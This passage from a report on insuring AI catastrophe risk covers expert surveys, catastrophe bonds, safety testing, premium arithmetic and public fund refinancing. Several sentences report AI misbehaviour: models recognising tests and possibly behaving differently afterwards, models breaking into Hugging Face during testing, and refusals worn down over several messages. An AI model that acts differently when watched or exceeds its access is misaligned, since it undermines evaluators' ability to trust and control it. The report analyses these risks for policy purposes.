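AI risks would be even harder to estimate, because most of a developer's losses would come from lawsuits. The Treasury tells insurers to leave legal liability out of the Ashburn estimate, and it has asked about liability only once, in 2020, because such claims are so hard to predict. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes, but argue that the damage from a bioweapon or a cyberattack would resemble what insurers already estimate. That comparison helps in estimating the cost of closing a hospital for a week, but not in predicting whether a court would hold the model's developer liable.

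### Paying experts for honest answers

Cristian Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would get its probabilities from a survey of experts. Developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do. About once a year, it would ask experts, including the developers' own, how likely a model of a given size is to cause a given disaster within a given time. The answers would set the fee scale until the next survey, and a developer that had skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model.

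The agency could not pay experts for accuracy, because it might wait a century to find out who was right. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The score for giving answer *k* is

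log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ)

where *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the average share they predicted (a geometric average, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them). Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe next year. Respondents predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. A yes scores log(0.3/0.2) = log(1.5), or about 0.41. A no scores log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13.

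Respondents also receive a score for their predictions, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The score is a weight that the organisers choose, multiplied by the sum over all answers of *x*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*x*ₖ), where *p*ₖ is the share the respondent predicted for answer *k*. With a weight of 1, everyone who predicted 20% in this example would lose about 0.03.

Experts do best by answering truthfully, provided that most of the others do too, because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen an alarming test result will guess that some colleagues have seen similar ones. She therefore expects more "yes" answers than colleagues who have seen nothing alarming do, and expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. A colleague who has seen nothing alarming expects "no" to be more common than predicted. A developer's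 staff could also report what their secret test results imply without revealing the results.

Experiments have given the method some support. Trout cites a 2013 study in which Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. Participants paid by the method claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than control groups did, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Those offered a truth-telling incentive based on the method admitted to more of them, especially the least defensible ones. The second study is the closer parallel, because the respondents were professionals with a reason to hide the answer. But they knew what they had done, whereas an AI expert does not know the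 chance of a catastrophe. The experiments show that the method can make people more honest, but they do not show that it makes a group of experts accurate, and Trout also wants more tests.

AI developers would have far more at stake. Suppose five developers split $150 million a year in fees equally, total fees are proportional to the share of yes answers, and each developer has one expert among the 100 respondents. If one developer's expert lies and answers no instead of yes, the yes share falls from 30% to 29%, total fees fall by $5 million and the developer saves $1 million. The lie lowers the expert's score by about 0.52 points. Each point would have to be worth about $1.9 million to cancel the gain, and at that rate every expert who honestly said no would lose about $250,000. The government would have to add a large flat payment to persuade anyone to take part.

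Trout's other remedy is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developer would then gain nothing by understating the risk, but it could raise its rivals' fees by overstating it. Trout counts on this incentive to break up any agreement among developers to give low answers.

Without that rule, collusion would be very profitable. If all five developers' experts switched from yes to no, each company would save $5 million, while each expert would lose only about $0.9 million in survey payments. Trout would fine colluders heavily, reward whistleblowers, and fill most of the panel with independent experts. He would also ban respondents from running their own polls just before the official one, because people who had seen a poll would copy it instead of relying on their own knowledge. Policing this would be difficult because researchers in the field often move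 between companies, universities and government.

The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the experts share, because it compares them only with one another. Suppose they all believed that the tail index in example B was 2 when it was really 1. They would all give the same answer, predict that everyone else would give it, and score zero, so the scores would not reveal the error. The scheme would then charge less than half of what the risk costs.

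Computing power is also a crude basis for the fee. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear reactors, which depended on a plant's maximum power, because operators could not reduce them by being more careful. A fee based on computing power alone has the same fault, since two developers training equally large models would pay the same even if only one had protected its model from theft. The survey could ask about safeguards, but most outside experts would not know enough about them to answer. Trout would also spend the fees on safety research instead of saving them to pay claims.

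### Probabilities from bond prices

Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if they underestimate a risk, which gives them a reason to look for mistakes that a panel of experts might share. In their AI Frontiers essay, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that a developer set up a separate company to sell these bonds. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon. If a defined event (the trigger) occurred, some or all of the investors' money (the collateral) would go towards the damage.

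The coupon reflects how likely investors think the trigger is. Reti and Weil calculate it as the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss. They assume investors would expect to lose 2% of the collateral a year and demand a multiple of 4 to 6 because the risk is unfamiliar, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Multiples on past catastrophe bonds have been roughly 2 to 5.

Inferring a probability from a price is much harder. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 2% if the multiple is 5, but 4% if it is 2. Investors demand a higher multiple when they are less sure of the probability, and for AI they would be very unsure. Reti and Weil guessed the 2% themselves, so their coupon is an illustration, not a market estimate.

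They think five developers might each pay $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. In example B the smallest catastrophe costs $5 billion, so any catastrophe would use up the whole bond. The bond's price would therefore give some indication of how often catastrophes happen, but not of the tail index. Estimating the tail index would take a second bond that paid out only when losses exceeded $50 billion. Investors would lose their money on that bond in one catastrophe in ten if *a* were 1 and one in a hundred if *a* were 2, so comparing the two bonds' prices would in theory show which value was right. In practice, the second bond's expected loss would be either 0.1% or 0.01% a year, and the extra return investors demanded for an unfamiliar risk would probably be much larger than the difference.

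A bond's price also reflects the chance that its trigger is met, which may differ from the chance of a disaster. If the trigger is a court award, investors can be fairly sure that the developer caused the harm, but victims may wait years for the money. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly, but it could pay out when no one was harmed or fail to pay out after a real disaster. Reti and Weil also consider a trigger based on the whole industry's AI losses, which avoids arguments about blame but makes careful developers share the cost of harm caused by careless ones. They suggest combining triggers, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it.

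Trout and colleagues reply that bonds cannot replace risk assessment, since investors know much less than developers and somebody must still pay for an expert assessment before the sale. Such bonds have remained a tiny part of the cyber market, where investors have much more information. Weil co-wrote that report but does not necessarily endorse this part.

Reti and Weil partly accept the point about information. They would adjust each developer's coupon using an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" of its safety practices, drawing on evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Investors would then rely largely on safety tests, so the bond price would not be a separate source of evidence. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers assumed. It could equally mean that investors could not estimate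 the risk. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, and would benefit if such a market developed.

### Safety tests as rating data

Insurers could instead test the AI system they are asked to cover. Trout and colleagues want them to use two kinds of test to set prices. Performance evaluations count a system's failures on realistic tasks to estimate how often it will cause a loss. In red teaming, specialists try to make the system do the most damaging things it can, which gives an idea of how large a loss could be.

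Simulated testing works well for small, frequent errors. If a customer-service agent wrongly promises a refund in 20 of 10,000 simulated conversations, at an average cost of $200, the expected loss is 40 cents per conversation, or $400,000 a year for a company that handles a million conversations annually. The insurer has this estimate before the agent serves any customers. It can also distinguish between companies that use the same model with different safeguards, which it could not do with an industry-wide average.

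Insurers have long used inspections to help set premiums. In the United States, they score a town's fire protection from 0 to 105.5, based on factors such as its fire crews and water supply, and charge less for property in towns that score well. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Fire insurers can check their scores against a century of fires, but nobody has yet shown how much a better red-teaming result reduces an AI developer's losses.

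A model can pass every test and still pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. Suppose testers try 10,000 times to get a model to help with a biological weapon and fail every time. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people made 100,000 such attempts a year, 30 could succeed. This estimate assumes that real attackers behave like the testers, but attackers invent new tricks and share them. Trout and colleagues also note that a model that refuses a request at first often complies after several more messages.

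Someone whose attempt succeeded would still have much to do before carrying out an attack, and tests of the model alone cannot show how many people would go on to do so. The research organisation RAND came closer in a 2024 exercise in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Having a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon, or another way to use the model. The result also covers only the models of the time, which are far weaker than today's.

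Test results go out of date for the same reason claims do, though insurers can replace them faster. Some AI standards already require new tests every quarter. The quality of a test also depends on how much access the developer gives the testers, and Trout and colleagues suggest lower premiums for developers that allow more. But lower premiums for good scores give developers a reason to train their models to pass the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their models sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during testing may not continue afterwards.

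Audits can check the organisation around the model, including whether a company keeps logs, limits what its agents can access and has a plan for responding to incidents. Trout and colleagues prefer audits to the usual questionnaires, which customers often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. But auditors vary. By some estimates more than 500 British firms offer AI assurance services, and few if any hold a certificate from the national accreditation body.

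Tests and audits are better at ranking developers than at measuring the risk they all share. An insurer that finds one developer's safeguards much easier to break than another's can justify charging the first developer more. But the insurer still cannot tell whether the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%, so it does not know how much to charge either one.

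## Setting the premium

An insurer that estimated the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% would charge about eight times as much as one that estimated it at 0.1%. At either estimate, most of the premium would pay for capital and very little would pay for expected claims.

### Expected loss, capital and expenses

The yearly premium *P* is the sum of three costs:

*P* = *E* + *r* × *K* + *X*

*E* is the expected loss for the year. *K* is the capital the insurer holds, and *r* is the yearly return investors want on it beyond what safe assets earn. *X* covers expenses such as inspectors, lawyers and claims staff.

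In example B with a tail index of 1.2 and payouts capped at $100 billion, a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year and costs the scheme $16.3 billion on average, so the expected loss is $163 million a year. Holding capital equal to the 99.5% expected shortfall requires $26.0 billion, which costs $1.56 billion a year at 6%. The premium before expenses is therefore $1.72 billion, and the expected loss is less than a tenth of it. Even $50 million a year in expenses would add only 3%.

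Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. The scheme in example B would pay out about 9% of its premiums on average, and nothing in 99 years out of 100.

| Tail index *a* | Expected loss | Cost of capital at 6% | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $98 million | $0.82 billion | $0.92 billion |
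| 1.2 | $163 million | $1.56 billion | $1.72 billion |
| 1 | $200 million | $1.98 billion | $2.18 billion |

The premium rises by a factor of 2.4 as the tail index falls from 2 to 1. The chance of a catastrophe matters more. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the premium at *a* = 1.2 would fall from $1.72 billion to about $210 million. The cost of capital matters most, because a state that wanted no return on the money it put at risk could charge developers $163 million instead of $1.72 billion.

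The few prices that insurers have mentioned are consistent with this arithmetic. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few of them would cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, whereas cyber policies typically cost 0.05% to 0.5%. Suppose an insurer in example B sells a $300 million policy that any catastrophe would use up, and holds $300 million of capital against it. Its expected loss is $3 million and its capital costs $18 million, so it must charge $21 million, or 7% of the limit. But an insurer that spread the same capital over many unrelated risks would need less of it per policy, and the same 7% would then imply a higher chance of catastrophe or a large allowance for uncertainty.

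### Charging for an unknown probability

Insurers add an allowance for ambiguity to their premiums. In surveys that Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros published in 1993, actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers all wanted higher premiums for hypothetical risks when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when they knew it.

One reason is capital. An insurer that thinks *a* is 1.2 but cannot rule out 1 may hold enough capital for the worse case. Its expected loss stays at $163 million, but its capital cost rises to $1.98 billion and its premium rises by about a quarter. Another reason is the winner's curse. If five insurers each guess the risk and the lowest price wins, the winner is probably the one that underestimated the risk most. Trout suggests that insurers learned to dislike ambiguity partly to protect themselves from this mistake.

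The charge can become very large after a shock. Before September 11, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The increase reflected both a new view of the danger and the capital that insurers had just lost.

A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of accident records found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, takes this as a sign that insurers can price catastrophes they have little experience of. However, premiums also cover the cost of capital and a charge for ambiguity, which must be subtracted to infer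 a probability. If these made up nine-tenths of a premium and were not subtracted, an insurer that expected one accident in 4,000 reactor-years would appear to expect one in 400.

The ambiguity charge could also give developers a reason to be open. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, calls it a tax on opacity, because a developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to evaluate. Few people outside the companies now evaluate the models, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says underwriters are therefore pricing uncertainty instead of risk. Better evaluations would still leave the tail index unknown.

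A public scheme with no competitors would not face the winner's curse, so it could justify a smaller ambiguity charge than private insurers make.

### A guarantee as a put option

Another way to price a government guarantee is to start from the finances of the company it covers. Robert Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, showed that a guarantee of a bank's deposits is equivalent to a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million. If its assets fall to $90 million, the owners hand over the bank and the guarantor pays the missing $10 million. The result for the owners is the same as if they had held a right to sell the assets for $100 million.

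Merton could therefore use the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published for options in 1973. With the interest rate set to zero for simplicity, the value of the guarantee is

*G* = *D* × N(−*d*₂) − *A* × N(−*d*₁)

where *d*₁ = ln(*A*/*D*)/(*σ*√*T*) + *σ*√*T*/2 and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*.

*A* is the value of the bank's assets, *D* is what it owes depositors, and *σ* is the volatility of the assets, or how widely their value swings in a year. *T* is the time in years until a supervisor next checks the bank. N is the normal distribution function, which turns *d*₁ and *d*₂ into probabilities.

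A fair premium should rise with a bank's risk and fall with its capital. For a bank with $110 million of assets, $100 million of deposits, 10% volatility and a yearly check, the guarantee is worth about $0.95 million a year. At 20% volatility it is worth $4.3 million. If the bank then raises its assets to $120 million with the same deposits, the value halves to $2.1 million. *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk* (Episcopos) adds that the standard calculation ignores the chance that the guarantee fund itself runs out.

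The formula also explains why an insured bank may be tempted to take more risk. *Bank Capital Adequacy, Deposit Insurance and Security Values, Part I* (1978) showed that if a bank makes its assets riskier without changing their value, its shares become worth more and the insurer's potential liability grows, because the owners keep the gains from good years and the insurer pays for the worst ones.

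Shareholders of an AI developer already hold a similar option, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose the developer in example B could pay at most $20 billion. At *a* = 1.2, and counting losses only up to $100 billion, a catastrophe would on average cost the developer $11.1 billion and leave $5.2 billion unpaid. With a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the expected unpaid loss is $52 million a year. It would be $80 million if the developer could pay only $10 billion, and $20 million if it could pay $50 billion.

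Without a public scheme, the victims bear that cost and cannot charge the developer for it. Uninsured depositors can demand more interest from a risky bank, but the neighbours of a hospital that an AI system shuts down have no contract with the developer. If a public scheme takes over the unpaid losses and charges the developer $52 million, the developer starts paying for cover it previously got free.

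Now suppose this developer could earn an extra $130 million by releasing a model early, which would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The release would add $163 million in expected harm, so it would do more harm than good. But the developer would bear only $111 million of that harm, so it would gain $19 million by going ahead. If the scheme raised the developer's premium by the remaining $52 million, the release would lose money and the developer would hold back. With a flat premium, it would go ahead. If the scheme also covered the first $20 billion at a flat price, the developer would keep the whole $130 million, and its incentive to release early would be stronger than with no insurance.

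The inputs are hard to find even in ordinary finance. Acker and Jacewitz, in *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, applied Merton's formula to four stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. Stablecoin issuers have no traded shares to infer volatility from, so Acker and Jacewitz used swings in the coins' prices. Their estimates ranged from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents a year per dollar insured, and the cost of insuring most issuers jumped during the banking turmoil of March 2023. Nagel and Purnanandam, in *Bank Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default*, describe a deeper fault in the formula. It assumes steady volatility, but a bank's volatility rises after bad news, so a premium based on calm years would be too low.

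Both problems would be worse for AI. A developer's share price moves mainly with its sales, its rivals and investor sentiment, so it would be a poor guide to a 1% chance of catastrophe. The formula also assumes that assets change value in many small steps against a known debt, whereas an AI catastrophe would create the debt in a single day. A developer with $60 billion of assets and no debts before the catastrophe would therefore pay nothing under Merton's formula. A scheme could use option pricing to work out how a premium should change with a developer's wealth and risk, but it would still need a catastrophe model such as example B to calculate the amount.

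### Sharing the total among developers

Once a scheme's total cost is known, it must be divided among developers. Most proposals would base each developer's share on either the scale of its activity or the care it takes.

| Basis for the share | What the developer can do to pay less | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Leave the market | Merge with a rival |
| Computing power | Train fewer or smaller models | Split a training run, or hide how efficient its algorithms are |
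| Revenue | Sell less | Record AI income under other products |
| Usage | Serve fewer requests | Release the model for others to run, so that nobody can count its use |
| Evaluation results | Fix the faults that tests find | Train the model to pass the tests |
| Audits | Keep logs, limit access, plan for incidents | Pick a lenient auditor |

Equal shares are the simplest way to divide the premium, but the least useful. If five developers split $1.72 billion equally, each owes $344 million no matter what it does. That bill might bankrupt a small developer, and two developers that merged would cut their joint payment from $688 million to $430 million.

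Computing power, revenue and usage at least track a developer's activity. A fee on computing power applies during training, before a dangerous model reaches anyone. Trout's proposed fee on each training run, which the survey of experts would set, works this way. Revenue is easy to check against audited accounts, but an unreleased model earns none and can still cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Usage tracks the danger more closely. Trout and colleagues would have insurers of AI products read it directly from the model provider's records, as some lorry insurers do with driving data. A firm that occasionally runs a document summariser would then stop subsidising one that runs fleets of customer-service agents.

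Activity can change during the year, so the scheme would need to adjust the bill. Weil suggests copying workers' compensation insurance, in which an employer pays on its estimated payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year. Some changes would trigger a new assessment at once, including a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), or abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

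None of these measures distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one of the same size. The fee for the old federal indemnity for nuclear plants had the same fault. Trout notes that the government set it by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure, so an operator could reduce it only by choosing a smaller reactor at the design stage, not by improving training or maintenance.

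Private nuclear insurers, which base premiums partly on their engineers' inspections, did better. Trout reports that their plant ratings correlate with the safety regulator's reports and the industry's confidential safety index, so the ratings appear to reflect real differences in safety. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security.

A public scheme could combine the two approaches by basing each developer's share on its activity and then adjusting it for safety. A developer with 30% of the industry's activity would start with a bill of $517 million. If the best safety rating reduced that by 40%, the largest difference nuclear insurers have offered, the developer would save $207 million a year and would have reason to spend up to that amount to earn the rating. If the scheme charged only the expected loss, the same discount would save it about $20 million.

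Developers should not choose who rates them, because so much money depends on the rating. Weil compares auditors whom developers select and pay with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when companies selling securities shopped for a favourable grade. He proposes that insurers hire the evaluators, because insurers lose money when a rating is wrong. A public scheme could also appoint evaluators and pay them from the premiums, but its officials would not lose their own money after a bad rating.

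### Whether cover makes developers more careful

Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers can make customers more careful through inspections, conditions and prices. Trout (2025) sets out a framework for judging which effect is stronger.

If a company would take the right amount of care without insurance, an insurer could only make things worse. Trout finds that frontier developers take far less care than that, which leaves room for insurers to improve matters. Developers could not pay for the worst disasters, they are racing for market share, and their rivals would capture much of the benefit from any safety research. One company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, which tempts each company to leave precautions to the others. Developers may also expect a government rescue, and start-up founders tend to be overconfident.

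How much insurers do to assess and reduce risk depends on several conditions. They work hardest on a few large customers, and by industry accounts they give far more attention to policies above about $100 million. When losses are small and frequent, they can wait for claims and adjust prices, but they have to study catastrophic risks beforehand. Specialists and mutuals do better than general insurers. An insurer also has more reason to pay for safety research if competitors cannot win over its customers once the research has made them safer. The law should hold developers liable without proof of fault, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help them win lawsuits than to prevent accidents.

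Trout concludes that a broad duty to insure with limits of about $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives. He would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry cover of about $2 billion or more, for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that no single developer owns. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers pool their money in a joint company if the developers did not.

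Studies of pollution insurance broadly support the framework. Trout's review finds that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks made them more careful. He cites a 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, which found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after a US state replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance that charged according to risk. American drivers who let insurers monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. But an insurer can learn a good deal about a fuel tank's chance of leaking from its age and construction, and nobody knows which features of an AI developer would predict its chance of causing harm.

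This is the main objection in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), which predicts that insurers will base AI premiums on a company's size and industry, as most cyber insurers do. Such premiums can keep an insurer solvent, but a customer cannot lower its premium by spending on safety. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that cyber insurers would spread good security practices. Instead, insurers relied on long questionnaires, partly because customers disliked intrusive checks and could switch to a competitor. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

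*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) describes insurers limiting liability without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, the lawyers whom insurers supply sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court. The insurer then loses the evidence it needs to learn which safeguards work. The paper makes an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are public and frequent enough to count.

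Trout accepts much of this but argues that crude premiums still help. A premium that rises with a developer's size makes expansion more expensive, even if it does not reward care, and he thinks the race between developers has pushed their activity too high. He also notes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as two-step login. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German firms in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. That gap overstates the effect of insurance if careful firms are more likely to buy cover, or if insurers turn careless ones away.

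Both sides want the law to require more disclosure. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also argues for this, on the grounds that better information would let insurers price a wider range of AI risks. Liability matters too, because a developer that victims cannot sue has little to insure. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI warns that insurance without liability will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause.

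Terrorism insurance offers less guidance than its prominence in the AI debate suggests. It does show that insurers can start pricing a danger they had ignored. After 2001, companies began selling models of terrorist attacks, and premiums came to differ at least between industries, except in countries such as France, where regulators set one national rate. But the owner of an office tower can do little to prevent an attack, so these premiums are little evidence of how an AI developer would respond to a premium.

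A public scheme would start at a disadvantage in encouraging care. Trout argues that national compensation funds with fixed fees create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance. His example is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel of oil. He considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A state insurer also has no owners who could go bankrupt, and politicians may hold its premiums down, as they have with flood insurance. However, Trout cites research on Switzerland's public housing insurers, which hold local monopolies, as evidence that a monopoly invests more in preventing losses.

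The state would also have a reason to limit the size of a catastrophe that private insurers lack. An insurer whose policy stops at $2 billion loses the same $2 billion whether a catastrophe costs $5 billion or $500 billion, so it would pay for precautions that make catastrophes rarer but gain nothing from those that only make them smaller. Weil replies that the two kinds of precaution mostly overlap, since protecting a model from theft or containing it during tests reduces both ordinary and extreme losses. Even so, he wants continued public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out, and legal liability for insurers that publish false risk assessments. A scheme that paid for losses from $15 billion to $100 billion would have good reason to go further and make cover conditional on measures that limit the size of a disaster, such as a tested way to shut down every copy of a model.

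## Refilling a fund that has run out

A scheme that charges the right premium can still run out of money, because a catastrophe may come early or cost more than assumed. Suppose the scheme in example B has saved $10 billion when a catastrophe costs $30 billion. It is $20 billion short and has six options.

A scheme whose fund has run out can borrow. At 4% interest, a $20 billion loan costs $800 million a year, four times what the scheme collects if it charges only the expected loss at a tail index of 1. It can levy the surviving developers, which comes to $5 billion each if four remain. It can raise premiums, which would need to bring in about $2.5 billion more a year to repay the loan over ten years. It can cut cover, which at worst means paying victims 33 cents on the dollar. The government can give it money that does not have to be repaid. Or the scheme can delay by valuing its debts optimistically,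 in the hope that the industry recovers before the claims fall due.

The right way to refill a fund depends on whether it lacks cash or has too few assets to cover what it owes. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of cash and expects to pay $12 billion of claims. Its balance is minus $2 billion, although it can pay today's claims. If it borrows $5 billion, it has $15 billion of cash and owes $17 billion, so the balance is still minus $2 billion. A $5 billion levy would raise the balance to plus $3 billion. Collecting $5 billion of future premiums early has the same effect as a loan, because the fund gives up that income later.

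### The FDIC after 2008

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Its fund held $52.8 billion at the end of March 2008, or 1.19% of insured deposits. According to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008 financial crisis, the law had kept the fund from growing. From 1996 to 2006, the FDIC could not charge healthy, well-rated banks while the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. At any given time in that decade, at least 90% of banks paid nothing, even though most were prosperous. Congress then lifted the restriction but ordered the FDIC to give premium credits to banks that had helped refill the fund in the 1990s, so the ratio of the fund to insured deposits barely moved before the crisis.

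Twenty-five banks failed in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010. By the end of 2009 the fund's balance was minus $20.9 billion, a fall of $73.7 billion in 21 months. Much of this was money the FDIC had set aside for failures it expected but had not yet paid out. That reserve grew from $583 million in March 2008 to $44 billion at the end of 2009. The FDIC's cash and Treasury securities fell more slowly, from about $53 billion in mid-2008 to just under $30 billion a year later, but in September 2009 it forecast that it would run short of cash early in 2010.

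The FDIC had already raised every bank's premium at the start of 2009, by 7 cents a year per $100 of deposits. It then imposed a special levy of $5.5 billion to keep the fund's balance above zero, but the balance was negative by the time banks paid on 30 September. On 30 December, it collected $45.7 billion by making banks pay 13 quarters of premiums in advance.

Banks preferred the advance payment to another levy. A levy immediately reduces a bank's profit and capital, and the industry had just reported a quarterly loss of $3.7 billion. A bank that pays in advance records the payment as an asset and writes it down as each premium falls due. Banks could also spare the money, since cash averaged 8% of their assets at the end of 2009, up from 5% before the crisis.

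The FDIC could have borrowed from the Treasury. In 2009 Congress raised its credit line from $30 billion to $100 billion, and to $500 billion until the end of 2010. The agency chose not to use it because the banks would have had to pay interest and because it wanted the fund to remain visibly the industry's own. But the credit line was part of the reason the FDIC could cut its planned levy of 20 cents per $100 of deposits by at least half, since it could borrow if more banks failed than it expected.

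The balance of the FDIC's deposit insurance fund became positive again in the second quarter of 2011. The fund rose back above 1.15% of insured deposits, the legal minimum it had fallen below in 2008, in 2016. The surviving banks paid for the recovery through their premiums, and in 2013 the FDIC refunded the advance payments it had not used.

### A target built from two crises

In 2010 Congress raised the legal minimum to 1.35% and abolished the upper limit on the fund. The FDIC's board also adopted a long-run target of 2%, based on a staff analysis that Felton (2025) describes in *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*. Staff took the fund's actual losses from 1950 to 2010 and simulated its investment income under different premium rates and rebates. They then calculated how large the fund would have had to be before each crisis to stay above zero without raising premiums during it. Before the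 2008 crisis, it would have needed to be about 2%.

Felton says in a footnote, however, that the fund would have needed more than 2.25% before the crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The 2% target would therefore have been slightly too low for one of the two crises it was based on. Felton treats 2% as a minimum.

The FDIC's deposit insurance fund has never reached 2% of insured deposits. At the end of 2025 it held $153.9 billion, or 1.42% of insured deposits (Gentry, *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*). At 2% it would have held about $217 billion. The ratio reached 1.50% in the third quarter of 2026 (Foster, 2026, *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter*).

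In June 2026, before its fund had reached the 2% target, the FDIC proposed cutting premiums for small banks by 2 cents per $100 a year, according to the Kansas City Fed. Its chairman, Travis Hill, is keeping the target but accepts that the fund will take longer to reach it, as Bloomberg Government's *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* reports. The banks' trade association wants the target reviewed. ABA Banking Journal (2026) traces it to a historical simulation and uncertainty during a crisis. Banks would save money if the target fell, but two crises in sixty years are indeed a small sample to base it on.

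An AI scheme would have no crises to replay, so it could not set a target this way.

### The levy after the 2023 failures

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and the government protected all their depositors, including those with more than $250,000. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost of this extra protection from the industry. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) set the levy at $16.3 billion. Banks paid 3.36 cents a quarter for every $100 of uninsured deposits they had held at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. Small banks therefore paid nothing, and the levy fell on banks with many large depositors, who had gained the most from the rescue.

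The FDIC collected the money over eight quarters and corrected the amount along the way. By late 2025 it was on course to collect $16.9 billion, slightly more than it then expected to lose, so it cut the last quarter's rate to 2.97 cents (FDIC, *Special Assessment Collection*). The new rate implies a final cost of about $16.7 billion.

The fund itself absorbed another $18.8 billion of losses from that year's failures, but it had held about $128 billion beforehand and never came near zero. The 2023 levy is therefore evidence that an insurer can charge surviving firms promptly and accurately, but not that it can do so after running out of money.

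### New Zealand's earthquake fund

New Zealand's state insurer for earthquakes, then called the Earthquake Commission (EQC), pays for damage to homes, up to a limit. Homeowners finance it through a levy on their private insurance. By the time of the first Canterbury earthquake in September 2010, EQC's fund had grown to just over NZ$6 billion, according to its *Managing Risk Premiums Reinsurance and the NDF*. The Natural Hazards Commission, as the insurer is now called, has held the fund in a mix of government securities and shares from around the world. An earthquake in Christchurch hardly affects world share prices, so holding shares was safer than it would be for an AI scheme.

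A much more destructive earthquake followed in February 2011, and more struck in June. In August 2011 the government raised its estimate of what the insurer owed by NZ$2.17 billion for the February earthquake and NZ$1.42 billion for the June earthquakes and other aftershocks, according to Scoop's *EQC's earthquake liability revised upwards*. The insurer's accounts showed a loss of NZ$7.1 billion against a fund of NZ$5.9 billion, leaving a gap of NZ$1.2 billion, according to Insurance Day's *NZ government left to fund NZ$1.2bn quake fund shortfall*.

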